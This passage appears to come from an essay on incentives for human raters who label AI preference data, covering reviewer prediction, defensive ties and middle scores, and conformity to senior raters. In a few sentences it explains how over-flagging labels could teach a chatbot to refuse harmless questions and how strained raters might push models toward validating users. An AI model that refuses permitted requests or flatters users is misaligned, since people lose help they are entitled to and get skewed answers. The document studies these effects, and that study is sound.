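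An honest rater who is always right agrees with the reviewer 65% of the time. When the long response contains an error, there is a 58% chance that the reviewer misses it and prefers that response. A rater who always picks the long response therefore agrees with the reviewer 75% of the time, but is right 40% of the time.

In Waggoner and Chen's version, both people are paid for matching, so once the rater always picks the long response, the reviewer should too, even when the error is glaring. Both then choose the long response every time, although it is worse in 60% of cases and both sometimes know it. An ordinary audit should not reach that point, because the reviewer gains nothing by matching the rater.

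Scores on a scale are more reliable than choices when people try to match each other's answers. Waggoner and Chen show that when two people report an average and their pay falls with the squared distance between their answers, reasoning about each other's answers leads them to the common-knowledge answer. When they instead report which of two outcomes is more likely, the same reasoning can lead both to report the wrong one. A preference label without a strength score is also a choice between two outcomes.

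### Experiments in which agreement pay helped

Experiments on paying for agreement have been more encouraging than the theory. In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested social and financial incentives on online workers doing content analysis, a judgment task with some room for interpretation. Workers did better than chance overall, though results varied considerably with difficulty. Two schemes clearly outperformed the others, according to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One punished workers for disagreement. The other was the Bayesian truth serum, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Purely social or psychological incentives had no measurable effect.

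The two winning schemes both made workers think about what other people would say, and accuracy still rose. Huaming Rao, Shih-Wen Huang and Wai-Tat Fu found something similar in their 2013 paper *What Will Others Choose?* Mechanical Turk workers saw a camera view of a place and located it on a map. Some earned a reward for being close to the true location, and others for being close to most other workers' answers. The second group was consistently more accurate.

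These results go against the worry about reviewer prediction, at least for tasks with an answer that careful people tend to find. A worker guessing where strangers will place a camera has little to go on except the picture, and so has to study it closely. But after 40 checks, raters know about their reviewer's length habit, and using it takes less effort than reading both responses. The workers in these experiments probably had no such shortcut, so the findings apply more to raters whose labels are compared with those of strangers than to raters who answer to one reviewer for months.

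Shared habits are a problem even among raters who don't know each other. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014) tests a remedy called the peer truth serum, a bonus scheme that pays workers for matching another worker's answer and pays more when that answer is rare. In the experiments, the scheme corrected biases and raised accuracy by up to 80%.

A similar adjustment would work in the length example. At w = 0.3, a rater with no preference either way has a 35% chance of passing with the shorter response and 65% with the longer one. If the platform counted each accepted short label as 1.86 accepted long ones, a rater with no preference would do equally well with either choice, and raters would again do best by labeling honestly. The platform would have to know w, though. If it overestimated w, it would push raters toward short responses.

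### What the mix of test items teaches

Raters can also learn to predict gold items. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by John Le and others, in which workers sorted search results by relevance. After qualifying in a training phase, workers got one visible gold item for every four ordinary questions. Workers whose accuracy fell too low got a warning to reread the instructions, and the system blocked those who didn't improve. The researchers varied how often each answer was correct among the training items. Individual workers were most precise, and majority votes most accurate, when every answer was correct equally often.

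One explanation is that raters learn which answer usually wins and fall back on it when unsure. Suppose the longer response wins in 80% of a project's gold pairs. A rater who assumes the same is true of ordinary pairs would start at odds of four to one in favour of the longer response, and would pick the shorter one only if the evidence from reading both favoured it by more than four to one. This rule is sensible if the longer response does win 80% of ordinary pairs, but otherwise it distorts the labels.

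The experiment doesn't prove that workers were predicting, because an even mix also gives people more practice with rare answers, which could improve their judgment. Either way, a project team can easily balance its gold pairs so that the correct choice is about equally often long or short, warm or neutral, and first or second.

### Where predicting the reviewer is the job

Under Coyne's extension model, a rater who predicts the designers' choices well is doing the job the company hired them for. OpenAI's summary raters, for example, learned to match the researchers' judgments, and nobody should blame them for trying to do so.

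This defence applies to predicting what the designers want, which the reviewer's verdict only approximates. In the length example, the reviewer was skimming. The designers presumably would not want raters to copy that habit, but a rater who predicts the reviewer's verdict copies it in exaggerated form.

Raters who predict the reviewer can exaggerate the designers' preferences even when the reviewer represents the designers perfectly. Suppose the designers would choose the warm response on 70% of one kind of close pair, and the rater can't tell which 70%. The rater's best chance of passing the audit is to choose the warm response every time. If nearly all the labels favour warmth, the reward model will learn a wider gap than the designers' own choices justify. The company could avoid this by asking raters for the percentage chance that the designers would choose each response. If it penalises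 raters by the square of their error, reporting 70% on all these pairs will score better over time than reporting 100%.

A rater who predicts the reviewer well also can't tell designers anything they would have missed. The rater in the three-case example knew that the long response contained an error but didn't report it, though designers presumably want to hear about errors. Predicting the reviewer is easier to defend on matters of style.

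### Withholding the reasons

If raters predict the reviewer's judgment because they know what the reviewer looks for, a company could stop telling them. Some contractors on OpenAI projects already follow a similar rule when they check whether others used AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on these projects. Reviewers were instructed not to tell evaluators why they suspected AI: "It is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for." They were also instructed to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and not to use AI or AI-detection tools themselves.

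The rule is about cheating, but its reasoning also applies to choosing between two responses. According to Cox, reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation such as too many dashes, and work finished very quickly. Signs like these are worth hiding, because a contractor who knew them could delete the dashes and wait ten minutes before submitting without improving the work.

Companies need some way to catch contractors who aren't judging at all. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. Mercor, which employed two of the three contractors on OpenAI projects, said it removes people immediately once it confirms that they used AI.

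Secrecy harms honest raters more. Suppose 10% of raters use AI, and reviewers catch 80% of them but also wrongly suspect 5% of the honest ones. More than a third of those suspected would be innocent. An innocent rater who likes dashes can't answer an accusation without knowing the grounds for it, or avoid the next one.

For preference labels, withholding reasons also removes the part of feedback that the meal and painting experiments suggest is most likely to teach. A rater who hears only "rejected" can try to raise their score by studying the guideline or the reviewer, and without the reason, studying the reviewer is easier. A company that hides reasons may get raters who learn less and predict the reviewer more. Raters could still infer a reviewer's habit, such as preferring longer responses, from the rejections alone.

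It makes more sense to decide for each reason whether to share it with the rater. If a reviewer rejects a label because the response contains a wrong dosage, the rater should be told, since the only way to act on that reason is to check dosages. The rater should also be told when the reason is a rule in the guideline. If the reviewer merely preferred a warmer tone and the guideline has no rule about it, the explanation mostly encourages the rater to imitate the reviewer.

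A company can also make the individual reviewer hard to predict. In the length example, suppose a share m of reviewers favour long responses when they skim and the rest favour short ones. The shorter response then passes with probability (1 − w)c + w(1 − m). If reviewers split evenly and the platform assigns them at random, the rater should pick the shorter response whenever c is above one half, which is the honest choice. If three-quarters of reviewers favour length and w = 0.3, the threshold is about 0.61 instead of 0.71. Random assignment doesn't help when all reviewers share the same habit. Raters would also get more contradictory corrections, and would learn less from them unless the reviewers explained them.

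### Labels that nobody reviews

Ordinary users who compare responses have no reviewer to predict. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two responses to their own question and asks which they prefer. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but point out that nobody has given them a reason to choose carefully. The platform also can't use the usual checks. It doesn't control what users ask, so it can't insert gold items, and it can't require anyone to answer twice.

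Cai and Li suggest drawing the two responses from two different models, one of them stronger. Let μ be the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model's response, and let η again be the share of pairs that a person judges carefully instead of guessing. The user then picks the stronger model with probability

½ + η(μ − ½).

If μ is 0.7, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an estimated η of one half. An algorithm estimates η for each user from their history, and the developer trains only on labels from attentive users. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the resulting models.

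The method has no reviewer, but it still penalizes unusual taste. In the version they analyse in most detail, Cai and Li assume that μ is the same for everyone, so a careful user who likes the weaker model's plainer style and picks it half the time looks the same as someone flipping a coin. They suggest grouping users when the assumption fails, which would help if users with the same taste also ask similar questions. For a company that wants to know what the public prefers, these labels at least don't include guesses about a reviewer. They are of little use to a company that wants its own guideline applied, because users have never read it.

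### The reviewer-swap test

It is hard to tell from a finished dataset whether raters were predicting the reviewer, because a predicted label looks the same as an honest one. A company could test for this by changing the reviewer and checking whether the labels shift toward the new reviewer's judgments. No published study appears to have done this with preference raters.

The company would first look for two reviewers with different habits. Both would label a few hundred pairs that the guideline has no rule for. One might pick the longer response 65% of the time and the other 35%, as they would in the example if each skimmed 30% of items and one favored longer responses while the other favored shorter ones. The company would then assign raters to the two reviewers at random for several weeks and afterwards move a random half of each group to the other reviewer. The raters who didn't move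 would show how much labels drift without a change of reviewer.

After the swap, raters who judge the responses should label as before, while raters who predict the reviewer should gradually move toward the new reviewer's habits once they have seen enough verdicts to recognise them. In the example, a rater who fully predicts would go from choosing the longer response 71% of the time to 29%, a shift of about 43 points. If only one rater in ten predicts, the average shift would be about four points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift, the company would need roughly 115 raters in each of the moved and unmoved groups, with 100 labels per person before the swap and 100 after. If three in ten predict, about 25 per group would be enough.

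Labels may also shift toward the new reviewer because that reviewer persuades raters with better arguments. The company can check this by including pairs that no reviewer will see and telling raters which ones they are. Raters who were only predicting the reviewer have no reason to follow either reviewer on those pairs, while raters who were persuaded should still label them as the new reviewer would. If labels still match the old reviewer weeks after the swap, even on unreviewed pairs, the rater's own judgment may have changed, which a test for prediction can't measure properly. The company should analyse factual pairs separately, since a careful rater should choose the true answer whoever checks it.

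The test only works if raters believe what the company tells them about unreviewed pairs, and many have little reason to trust a platform that won't explain how it scores them. A rater who honestly prefers short answers could also fall below the removal threshold just because the company moved them to a reviewer who likes long ones. The company can't announce that scores won't count during the test, because the threat of a bad score is part of what makes raters predict the reviewer. It could instead decide in advance, without telling raters, not to remove anyone over verdicts from the test, and make up any lost pay afterwards.

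Platforms may already have usable data, since reviewers leave and raters change teams. Comparing each rater's labels in the weeks before and after such a change would take very little work. This comparison would give weaker evidence than randomly reassigning reviewers, because a new reviewer often arrives with a new project or a revised guideline, and either could change the labels.

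## Caution caused by fear of a bad score

Raters can predict a reviewer only if they know the reviewer's habits. If the reviewer is unfamiliar or their verdicts seem random, a rater may instead look for the label that is hardest to mark wrong. This defensive caution means favoring ties, middle scores, skips or easily defended choices to avoid a rejection.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a rental contract in under 100 words. Response A is 108 words long and warns that the rent can double after a year. Response B is 95 words long and leaves out the warning. The rater thinks A is clearly better but worries that the reviewer will care about the word limit. They could record a tie, give both responses a middle score or skip the pair. They could also pick B, which is easier to defend because anyone can count words, while the importance of the warning is a matter of judgment. If the project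 also asks whether responses are harmful, a cautious rater may flag anything doubtful.

Skipping hard pairs can raise a rater's score a lot. Suppose a rater's chance of acceptance varies evenly between 50% and 100% across pairs, and the rater can estimate it for each pair. If they label everything, reviewers will accept 75% of their labels. If they skip every pair with less than an 80% chance, reviewers will accept 90%. Skipping puts the rater well above an 80% removal threshold without any improvement in their judgment, and leaves the hardest 60% of the pairs to other people.

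### A score that nobody believes

Some projects ask raters to score each response, for example from 1 to 7. Suppose a rater thinks response A deserves a 7. Half of the project's reviewers would agree, and half would give it a 3 because of its extra words. The rater doesn't know which reviewer will check the label, and the penalty is the squared difference between the rater's score and the reviewer's.

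Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the rater's score and the reviewer's, and the reviewer is equally likely to give 7 or 3. A rater who reports 7 loses no points if the reviewer gives 7 and 16 points if the reviewer gives 3, which averages to 8. Reporting 3 also loses 8 points on average, while reporting 5 loses 4 whichever score the reviewer gives. The best report is therefore 5, though neither the rater nor any of the reviewers thinks the response deserves a 5.

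In general, if the rater expects the reviewer's score to have mean m and variance V, reporting x costs

V + (x − m)²

on average, so the best report is always m. The rater's own opinion doesn't appear in the formula. If everyone would give response B a 5, the honest scores put A two points ahead, but the cautious ones make the pair a tie.

Whether hedging pays depends on the scoring rule.

| Rule | Reporting 3 or 7 | Reporting 5 | Best report |
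|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty is the squared distance | Costs 8 on average | Costs 4 | 5 |
| Penalty is the distance | Costs 2 on average | Costs 2 | Anything from 3 to 7 |
| Reviewer accepts scores within two points | Passes half the time | Always passes | 5 |
| Reviewer accepts scores within one point | Passes half the time | Never passes | 3 or 7, among others |

Exam boards require examiners to mark within a set tolerance of a senior examiner's marks, according to the Cambridge Assessment article *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners*. A wide tolerance allows for honest disagreement but also makes hedging safer.

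Under the plain distance rule, 5 is no better than 7 on average, but the penalty for a 5 is always 2, while the penalty for a 7 is either 0 or 4. Huang, Fleisig and Klein's survey on Mechanical Turk, *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), found that workers preferred reliable, reasonable pay to uncertain, very high pay. Raters with similar attitudes to risk would probably choose the 5.

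### Separating ability from willingness to commit

When raters mark more ties after a company tightens its audits, they may have become worse at telling responses apart or less willing to pick one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s to study how people judge whether they saw or heard something faint, has separate measures for the two.

Suppose one response in a pair is clearly better. Each time a rater reads the pair, they form an impression x, positive if A seems better and negative if B does. These impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of d/2 when A is better or −d/2 when B is, where d measures the rater's ability to tell the responses apart. The rater picks A if x is above k, B if x is below −k, and otherwise records a tie, so a higher k means a more cautious rater.

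| Rater | d | k | Right | Tie | Wrong | Right, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always commits | 2 | 0 | 84% | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Same ability, more cautious | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 24% | 7% | 91% |
| Better at judging, always commits | 2.7 | 0 | 91% | 0% | 9% | 91% |

A scorecard that ignores ties gives the cautious rater and the better rater the same 91%. A company that reported this figure could mistake caution for better judgment. To tell them apart, it needs the share of right labels and the share of wrong labels among all the pairs, including ties. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. Then

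d = z(right) − z(wrong) and k = −½[z(right) + z(wrong)].

For the cautious rater, z(right) is 0.5 and z(wrong) is −1.5, which gives back d = 2 and k = 0.5.

The method works only on pairs with a known answer. It also can't identify raters who choose the response that is easier to defend. A rater who picks the 95-word summary for its length is marked wrong, so their d falls just as it would if they hadn't noticed the missing warning. To tell the two cases apart, the company would have to ask raters which response they thought was better, and they might not answer honestly.

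Signal detection also describes over-flagging. Suppose d is 2, and raters flag a response when it seems more like a harmful one than a harmless one. They catch 84% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 16% of harmless ones. If they lower their threshold for flagging by half a unit, they catch 93% and wrongly flag 31%. If 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful, raters using the lower threshold catch about five more harmful responses and wrongly flag about 142 more harmless ones.

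### What a reward model learns from cautious labels

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for ties, so developers commonly drop them or split each one evenly between the two responses. Suppose 75% of raters would choose A if they had to pick one, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.10. If their impressions follow the same kind of bell curve and they all have a k of 0.5, then 57% choose A, 12% choose B and 31% record a tie. Dropping the ties leaves 83% for A, and the gap rises to 1.55. Splitting them gives A 72%, and the gap falls to 0.97. Splitting distorts the gap less in this example, but both methods change it even though no rater has changed their mind.

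Dropping ties does more harm if some raters are more cautious than others. In the earlier example of 100 raters, the warm response got 78% of the labels and the reward model's gap was 1.27. Suppose the 30 raters whose taste differed from the reviewer's get tired of rejections and replace half of their choices of the neutral response with ties. If the developer drops those ties, the warm response's share rises to 84% and the gap grows to about 1.68. The minority's opinions partly disappear from the data, even though the developer hasn't removed any raters.

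Compressed scores matter when training uses the size of the difference between scores. If every rater halves every difference, the reward model learns the right ranking with smaller gaps, and the developer can compensate by weakening the penalty for drift when training the chatbot. Uneven compression is harder to fix. Raters may hedge more on medical questions, where reviewers are strict, than on poems. If the gap between a good and a bad medical answer shrinks from 2 to 1 while the gaps for poems stay the same, and the penalty strength β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the good medical answer by about 7 instead of 55.

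### Evidence from judges, examiners and crowd workers

The strongest evidence that people hedge when someone checks their judgments comes from figure skating. In *Outlier Aversion in Subjective Evaluation* (2008), Lee used scores from the World Figure Skating Championships between 2001 and 2003 and found that judges adjusted their scores to reach a targeted level of agreement with the other judges. In an earlier version, *Extreme Sports Evaluation* (2004), he attributes this to judges being assessed by how closely their scores matched. He also followed individual judges and used a change in the judging system as a natural experiment. The spread of scores depended on how the system assessed the judges, which is the best reason to think that assessment caused the hedging.

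Lee's judges moved their scores toward each other's, which isn't always toward the middle of the scale. When everyone expects a skater to get a nearly perfect score, that is the safe score to give. The finding therefore supports the general prediction that people report what they expect their assessors to accept, and it supports middle scores only when assessors could favor either a high or a low score. Skating judges also score in public, and national loyalties may influence them, so the effect probably differs in size for preference raters.

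Examiners also have a reason to hedge. According to *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, exam boards most often monitor examiners by hiding gold items in their queues, typically about 5% of the total. *Marking consistency metrics an update* notes that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark, but that the system doesn't capture this. An examiner who would give an unusual but legitimate mark therefore has a reason to move toward the mark that a senior examiner probably gave.

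Eckes and Jin (2021) call examiners' tendency to score near the middle of a scale centrality, and the opposite tendency extremity. Centrality isn't evidence of fear, because some people avoid the ends of any scale. To show that monitoring causes centrality, researchers would have to compare the same examiners with and without monitoring.

The evidence on crowd workers comes from their own accounts of their behavior. *Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 1,092 comments that 391 American workers wrote about Mechanical Turk's participation agreement. The agreement let people who posted tasks reject work, keep it, and not pay for it. A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which determined what other tasks they could get.

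Workers described avoiding unfamiliar clients and choosing short tasks with clear standards over longer, less defined ones. One used a character counter to write 50 characters more than the minimum. Another said many workers spent hours on "research into avoiding unfair rejections". Some of this is like skipping difficult pairs, and writing past the minimum satisfies a standard the client can check.

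Of the 437 comments about rejection that McInnis and colleagues found, 303 came from two discussion threads about rejected work, so the count doesn't show how often workers think about rejection when nobody raises it. They also didn't compare the workers' accounts with their work. Most participants used the site for extra money, so people who depend on a rating platform for most of their income may be more cautious than these participants.

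Recent accounts from AI raters describe fear but don't show how it affects their labels. The communications expert who spoke to Bianet in 2026 said that colleagues openly worried that a single poorly rated task could end their work, and that team leads rarely answered questions about changing guidelines. The number of people on the project had also tripled, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. Workers who saw the available work shrink like this had reasons besides their scores to be anxious.

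Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain changes which responses raters prefer, but they haven't measured the effect. The distress reports they cite come mostly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about preference raters. They predict that strained raters would come to prefer responses that immediately validate a user's feelings, and that models trained on their labels would refuse less often on borderline safety questions. Defensive caution would have a different effect, because over-flagging would make models refuse more often.

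Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's calculations also apply to caution, because a shift that many raters share doesn't average out. They assume, for illustration, that 20% of labels come from affected raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose one kind of response. The overall preference for that kind of response then moves from 50% to 53%, and the reward model's gap moves from 0 to 0.12. With a β of 0.5, training would raise the odds of that kind of response by about 27%.

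The proposed audit would give models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how quickly and how strongly the answers validate the user. A pilot would test these measures on three versions of Tulu 3, an open model. Even a clear result wouldn't show that the raters' state was the cause, because nobody would have observed the raters. Testing the prediction that raters' preferences change with exposure would require company records of individual raters over time, which could also show whether ties become more common after a warning.

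### Other reasons for ties and middle scores

Time limits could also produce noncommittal labels, even from raters who don't fear a bad score. Patent examiners have to find reasons to reject an application, which takes time. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced the time allowed for each application, and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. They estimate that the Patent Office would grant nearly 20% fewer patents if all examiners had as much time as those given the most. Similarly, a tie may be the quickest decision for a rater who has twenty minutes, especially if the form asks for a longer explanation for picking a winner.

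Vague guidelines may also lead to ties, for example when a rater can't tell from them whether the word limit matters more than the warning about rent. The rater may also be honestly uncertain, because the two responses are equally good or because each is better in a way that the rater can't weigh against the other. Those ties are accurate labels, and a company that discouraged them would get arbitrary choices instead.

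A vague guideline gives raters more reason to fear a rejection, since they can't tell in advance what the reviewer will accept. McInnis and colleagues list unclear standards among the main risks that Mechanical Turk workers described. Clearer rules would probably reduce both kinds of tie.

### Comparing audited and unaudited items

To test whether fear of a bad score makes raters cautious, a company could have them label some pairs that a reviewer will check and some that nobody will check, and tell them which are which. It should assign pairs to the two conditions at random, with each pair audited for some raters and unaudited for others, so that the two sets are equally difficult. The guideline, time limit and pay should be the same for both. The company would compare how often raters record ties, give middle scores and skip pairs in each condition.

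| Cause | Audited compared with unaudited pairs | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a bad score | More ties, middle scores and skips | Removing the consequences of a rejection |
| Time limits | About the same | Allowing more time |
| Vague guidelines | About the same, unless vagueness adds to fear | Adding a rule that covers the pair |
| Honest uncertainty | About the same | Little, since the responses really are close |

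Auditing could also make raters read more carefully, which might lead them to find more real ties or fewer. The company should therefore include pairs with a known answer and estimate d and k in each condition. Defensive caution would raise k on audited pairs and leave d unchanged, while greater care would raise d. If d falls on audited pairs, raters may be choosing responses that are easy to defend over better ones.

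Suppose raters record ties on 20% of unaudited pairs, each rater labels 100 pairs in each condition, and the effect of auditing varies between raters with a standard deviation of five percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in ties to 25%, the company would need about 20 raters. For the same chance of detecting a rise to 22%, it would need about 115.

Existing records can't replace this experiment if raters don't know which labels reviewers will check. A rater who knows that one label in 20 will be checked, but not which one, has to treat every label as if it will be. Caution would then affect checked and unchecked labels equally, so comparing them would show no difference even if fear of a bad score made raters much more cautious.

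Raters may also doubt that unaudited pairs won't count. The company could instead vary the share of labels it says it will check, for example 5% in some batches and 50% in others. If caution comes from fear of rejection, ties should be more common in the 50% batches. Raters wouldn't have to believe that any batch is completely safe, though they would still have to believe the percentages.

### Keeping coaching apart from removal

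A rater who asks a reviewer for help with a difficult pair reveals uncertainty to someone whose verdicts may lead to the rater losing their work. A company could avoid this by using coaches whose verdicts never affect a rater's score, and basing removals on separate checks, such as pairs with a clear answer. Raters could then commit to a label on a contestable pair and hear an argument against it without risking their score. A few unlucky verdicts can push a good rater below a threshold, and that would also matter less under this arrangement.

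McInnis and colleagues suggest two other ways to make honest mistakes less harmful to workers. A task could check for errors while the worker is still doing it, so that the worker can stop without a rejection on their record. They acknowledge that this might help dishonest workers learn which items are tests. Clients could also let a worker fix rejected work, although on Mechanical Turk they would have to set up a new task for that worker alone. This would help less with preference labels, since a rater can just pick a different response.

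Feedback without consequences may do less to keep raters careful, since the visible gold items in the face-box experiment always came with a warning or a bonus. A coach may discover that a rater is pasting in AI-written answers, and few companies would agree to ignore that. A reasonable rule would let coaches report fraud but not disagreement. Raters would still have to trust the company to follow the rule, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether this arrangement reduces caution in preference rating.

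### When caution is desirable

Some caution makes labels better. A doctor asked to compare two answers about tax law should skip the pair, since a confident guess would look the same in the data as expert judgment. Skips become a problem when raters use them to avoid every difficult pair in their own field, because less careful raters may then label those pairs. A platform can discourage this by asking raters to explain each skip.

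The strongest case for caution concerns harm. Missing a response that explains how to make a weapon is much worse than wrongly flagging a chemistry lesson. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, flagging is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above

F / (F + M).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, raters should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. Many of those flags will be wrong, and someone who saw only the false alarms might think the raters were overcautious.

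The formula works only if M and F measure the harm to the people who use the chatbot. A rater who would lose their work over one missed harm, but would get only a short correction for a false alarm, might treat a miss as 99 times as bad and flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. The chatbot could then learn to refuse many harmless questions. If the company wants raters to flag at 10%, it can tell them so and penalise misses nine times as heavily as false alarms.

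## Conformity to senior raters' taste

Months of corrections from one senior rater can change a rater's own judgment as well as the labels they submit. Conformity is a shift in that judgment toward the judgment of senior raters. A rater who submits the label they expect the reviewer to accept, but still prefers the other response, has not conformed.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draft a reply to an angry customer. Response A opens with two sentences of apology, while response B goes straight to the refund. The guideline has no rule about apologies. A new rater prefers B, but the senior rater who reviews their work prefers A and keeps rejecting labels like this one. The new rater might start choosing A just to pass review, even though they would still send B to a customer of their own. They have conformed to the senior rater's taste only if they would now send A.

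A rater who only predicts the senior rater's choice submits the same labels as one who has come to share the senior rater's taste. The company can recover the predicting rater's own opinion by removing the reviewer. A rater who has conformed no longer holds the old opinion, so the company would need that rater's earlier labels or a different rater. The change may also be an improvement, for example if the senior rater explained that angry customers tend to read a reply without an apology as a brush-off, and the rater agreed after thinking about it.

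### Relabeling pairs that nobody will review

A company can test for conformity by having raters relabel contestable pairs when they know nobody will review the labels. If their labels still lean toward the senior rater's taste, the raters' own judgment has probably changed.

Every rater would label 100 contestable pairs before meeting a reviewer. The company would then randomly assign raters to teams whose senior raters either like apologies or don't. After two months, the raters would label one set of pairs for review as usual and another that nobody will review. The unreviewed set should mix the original pairs with new ones, because raters may remember their answers to the original pairs, and a shift on new pairs would show that they apply the senior rater's taste more generally.

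Suppose one kind of team chooses the apologetic reply on 70% of reviewed pairs and 62% of unreviewed pairs, while the other chooses it on 50% of both. The gap is 20 points with review and 12 without, so about 60% of the senior raters' effect persists without a reviewer, and the other 40% looks like prediction. If raters' percentages vary with a standard deviation of 13 points, 27 raters on each side give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap. The company would need more raters if teammates influence each other. It would also need several senior raters on each side, because a gap between two individuals could come from something other than their taste in apologies.

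During the unreviewed labeling, raters have to believe that nobody will review their labels. Using former raters could avoid this problem, since reviewers can no longer affect their pay, but the company would have to include the people it removed as well as those who left by choice. Habit can also look like conformity, because a rater who has picked apologetic replies for two months may keep doing so without thinking. Repeating the unreviewed labeling several weeks after the reviews end would help rule out habit.

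### How long an adopted opinion lasts

Nobody seems to have published this test with preference raters. Experiments on other kinds of judgment have checked whether people keep opinions they picked up from others, and their results differ.

In *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (2014), participants rated the attractiveness of faces, saw a peer group's rating of each face, and rated the faces again one, three or seven days or three months later. The group's opinion affected their ratings for no more than three days. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, the participants were Chinese college students who rated 280 photographs, and the peer rating was the supposed average of 200 other students. The participants saw only a number from strangers, without reasons, which is a much weaker influence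 than months of explanations from a senior colleague.

*Social Norms Shift Preferences for Healthy and Unhealthy Foods* also tested people three days after they had seen peer ratings. Those whose peers appeared to favor healthy foods rated unhealthy foods 3.95 on average, compared with 4.60 among people who had seen no peer ratings. They rated new foods much as they rated the foods they had already seen, so they weren't just remembering particular numbers.

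*Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the situation of a rater with one regular reviewer. Participants judged whether spiral patterns looked more like spokes or rings, with the midpoint at 45 degrees. On each trial, they made a choice, saw a partner's choice, and then judged a similar pattern. The partner was really an algorithm, which in one group put the boundary at 60 degrees.

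After 450 trials over about an hour and a half, the 21 people in that group had moved their own boundary from 46.5 to 56.2 degrees, based on tests they took before and after training without seeing a partner's choices. Seventeen of them came back six weeks later, and their boundary had barely moved since the end of training. People who trained alone or with an unbiased partner showed no significant change.

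In signal detection terms, the biased partner moved the point at which participants changed their answer but didn't change their ability to tell the patterns apart. Experience protected people only partly. Another 20 participants first practiced for 1,800 to 3,600 trials with correct answers, and 90 minutes with a biased partner still moved their boundary by about 5.6 degrees.

Paid raters see hundreds of verdicts from the same person, so the six-week result is probably a better guide than the three-day one. However, people are unlikely to have strong feelings about where spokes become rings, and a rater who dislikes effusive apologies may take longer to conform. Participants also returned to the same laboratory to do the same task, which may have prompted them to answer as they had before.

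In *Do we advise as one likes?*, advisers who had moved toward an advisee's opinion were less likely to keep the new position when they then advised someone else than when they advised the same person again. Part of their shift was therefore specific to that advisee, as it is when a rater chooses labels by predicting a reviewer's judgment.

### How senior raters' taste spreads

Deferring to a more experienced colleague often makes sense on factual pairs, because the colleague is more likely to be right. That reasoning doesn't apply to matters of taste, such as which of two apologies is better, but a rater who can't tell the two kinds of disagreement apart will defer on both. Zhan and colleagues found that people switched to their partner's choice more often when they were less sure of their own, and that those who switched ended up more confident than those who didn't. New raters are therefore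 probably the most open to influence, and may soon feel sure of opinions they took from someone else.

Repeated explanations from one senior rater can also change what a rater looks for. A rater who reads "this feels cold" on fifty rejected labels will start to check every response for coldness, and may pay less attention to qualities the senior rater never mentions.

The Guardian reported in September 2025 that raters working on Google's models through the contractor GlobalLogic had to meet and reach a consensus when they disagreed about a response. One rater said that, in practice, the "more domineering" person made the other change their answers.

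The Guardian's account is one person's description and doesn't show how often this happened. The domineering rater may not have been the more senior one, and a rater who gives way in a meeting has conformed only if they would make the same choice alone a week later. Either way, the meetings make agreement useless as a measure of quality. If two raters agree on 70% of pairs beforehand and one of them yields in four out of five disputes, the final record shows 100% agreement, but 24% of the labels are the domineering rater's choice over a colleague's objection.

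Google told the Guardian that ratings are one of many aggregated data points that help it measure how well its systems work, and that they don't directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, pressure in these meetings would distort Google's measurements rather than its training data. A version of Gemini whose style suited the more assertive raters would score too well, and Google might release it partly for that reason.

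Promotion can make senior raters' taste more uniform even if nobody changes their mind. In an invented example, 60 of 100 raters like apologies and 40 don't, and the reviewers start with the same split. A reviewer accepts 85% of labels from raters who share their taste and 75% from the others. The company assigns 50 of each rater's labels to reviewers at random, and the ten raters with the most accepted labels become the next reviewers. The share of reviewers who like apologies rises from 60% to about 72% after one round, 84% after two and 92% after three. The new reviewers may sincerely believe they were promoted for good judgment.

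### Whether newcomers undo it

Psychologists have tested how long an arbitrary opinion survives as a group's members change. A still point of light in a dark room seems to move, and people who estimate the distance aloud together settle on a shared range. In MacNeil and Sherif's *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, groups left to themselves usually settled at around four to six inches. In other groups of four, three confederates gave estimates of around 12 inches in one condition and 18 in another.

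After every 30 judgments per person, a newcomer replaced one member, until no confederates remained. Eight more generations of newcomers followed. Newcomers conformed less to the more extreme estimates. MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups in each condition, but an earlier experiment they describe, by Jacobs and Campbell in 1961, had a similar result. Its confederates reported 15 to 16 inches where about four was normal, and later estimates fell sharply back toward normal. Jacobs and Campbell suggested this was partly because each newcomer judged slightly lower than the people they had learned from.

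An arbitrary rule can last much longer when it is easy to follow, as "prefer the reply that apologises" is. MacNeil and Sherif also describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan, in which groups learned arbitrary procedures for a number game. Groups replaced complicated procedures with easier ones by the fourth generation, but kept easy procedures for all 11 generations, even though others would have been just as easy.

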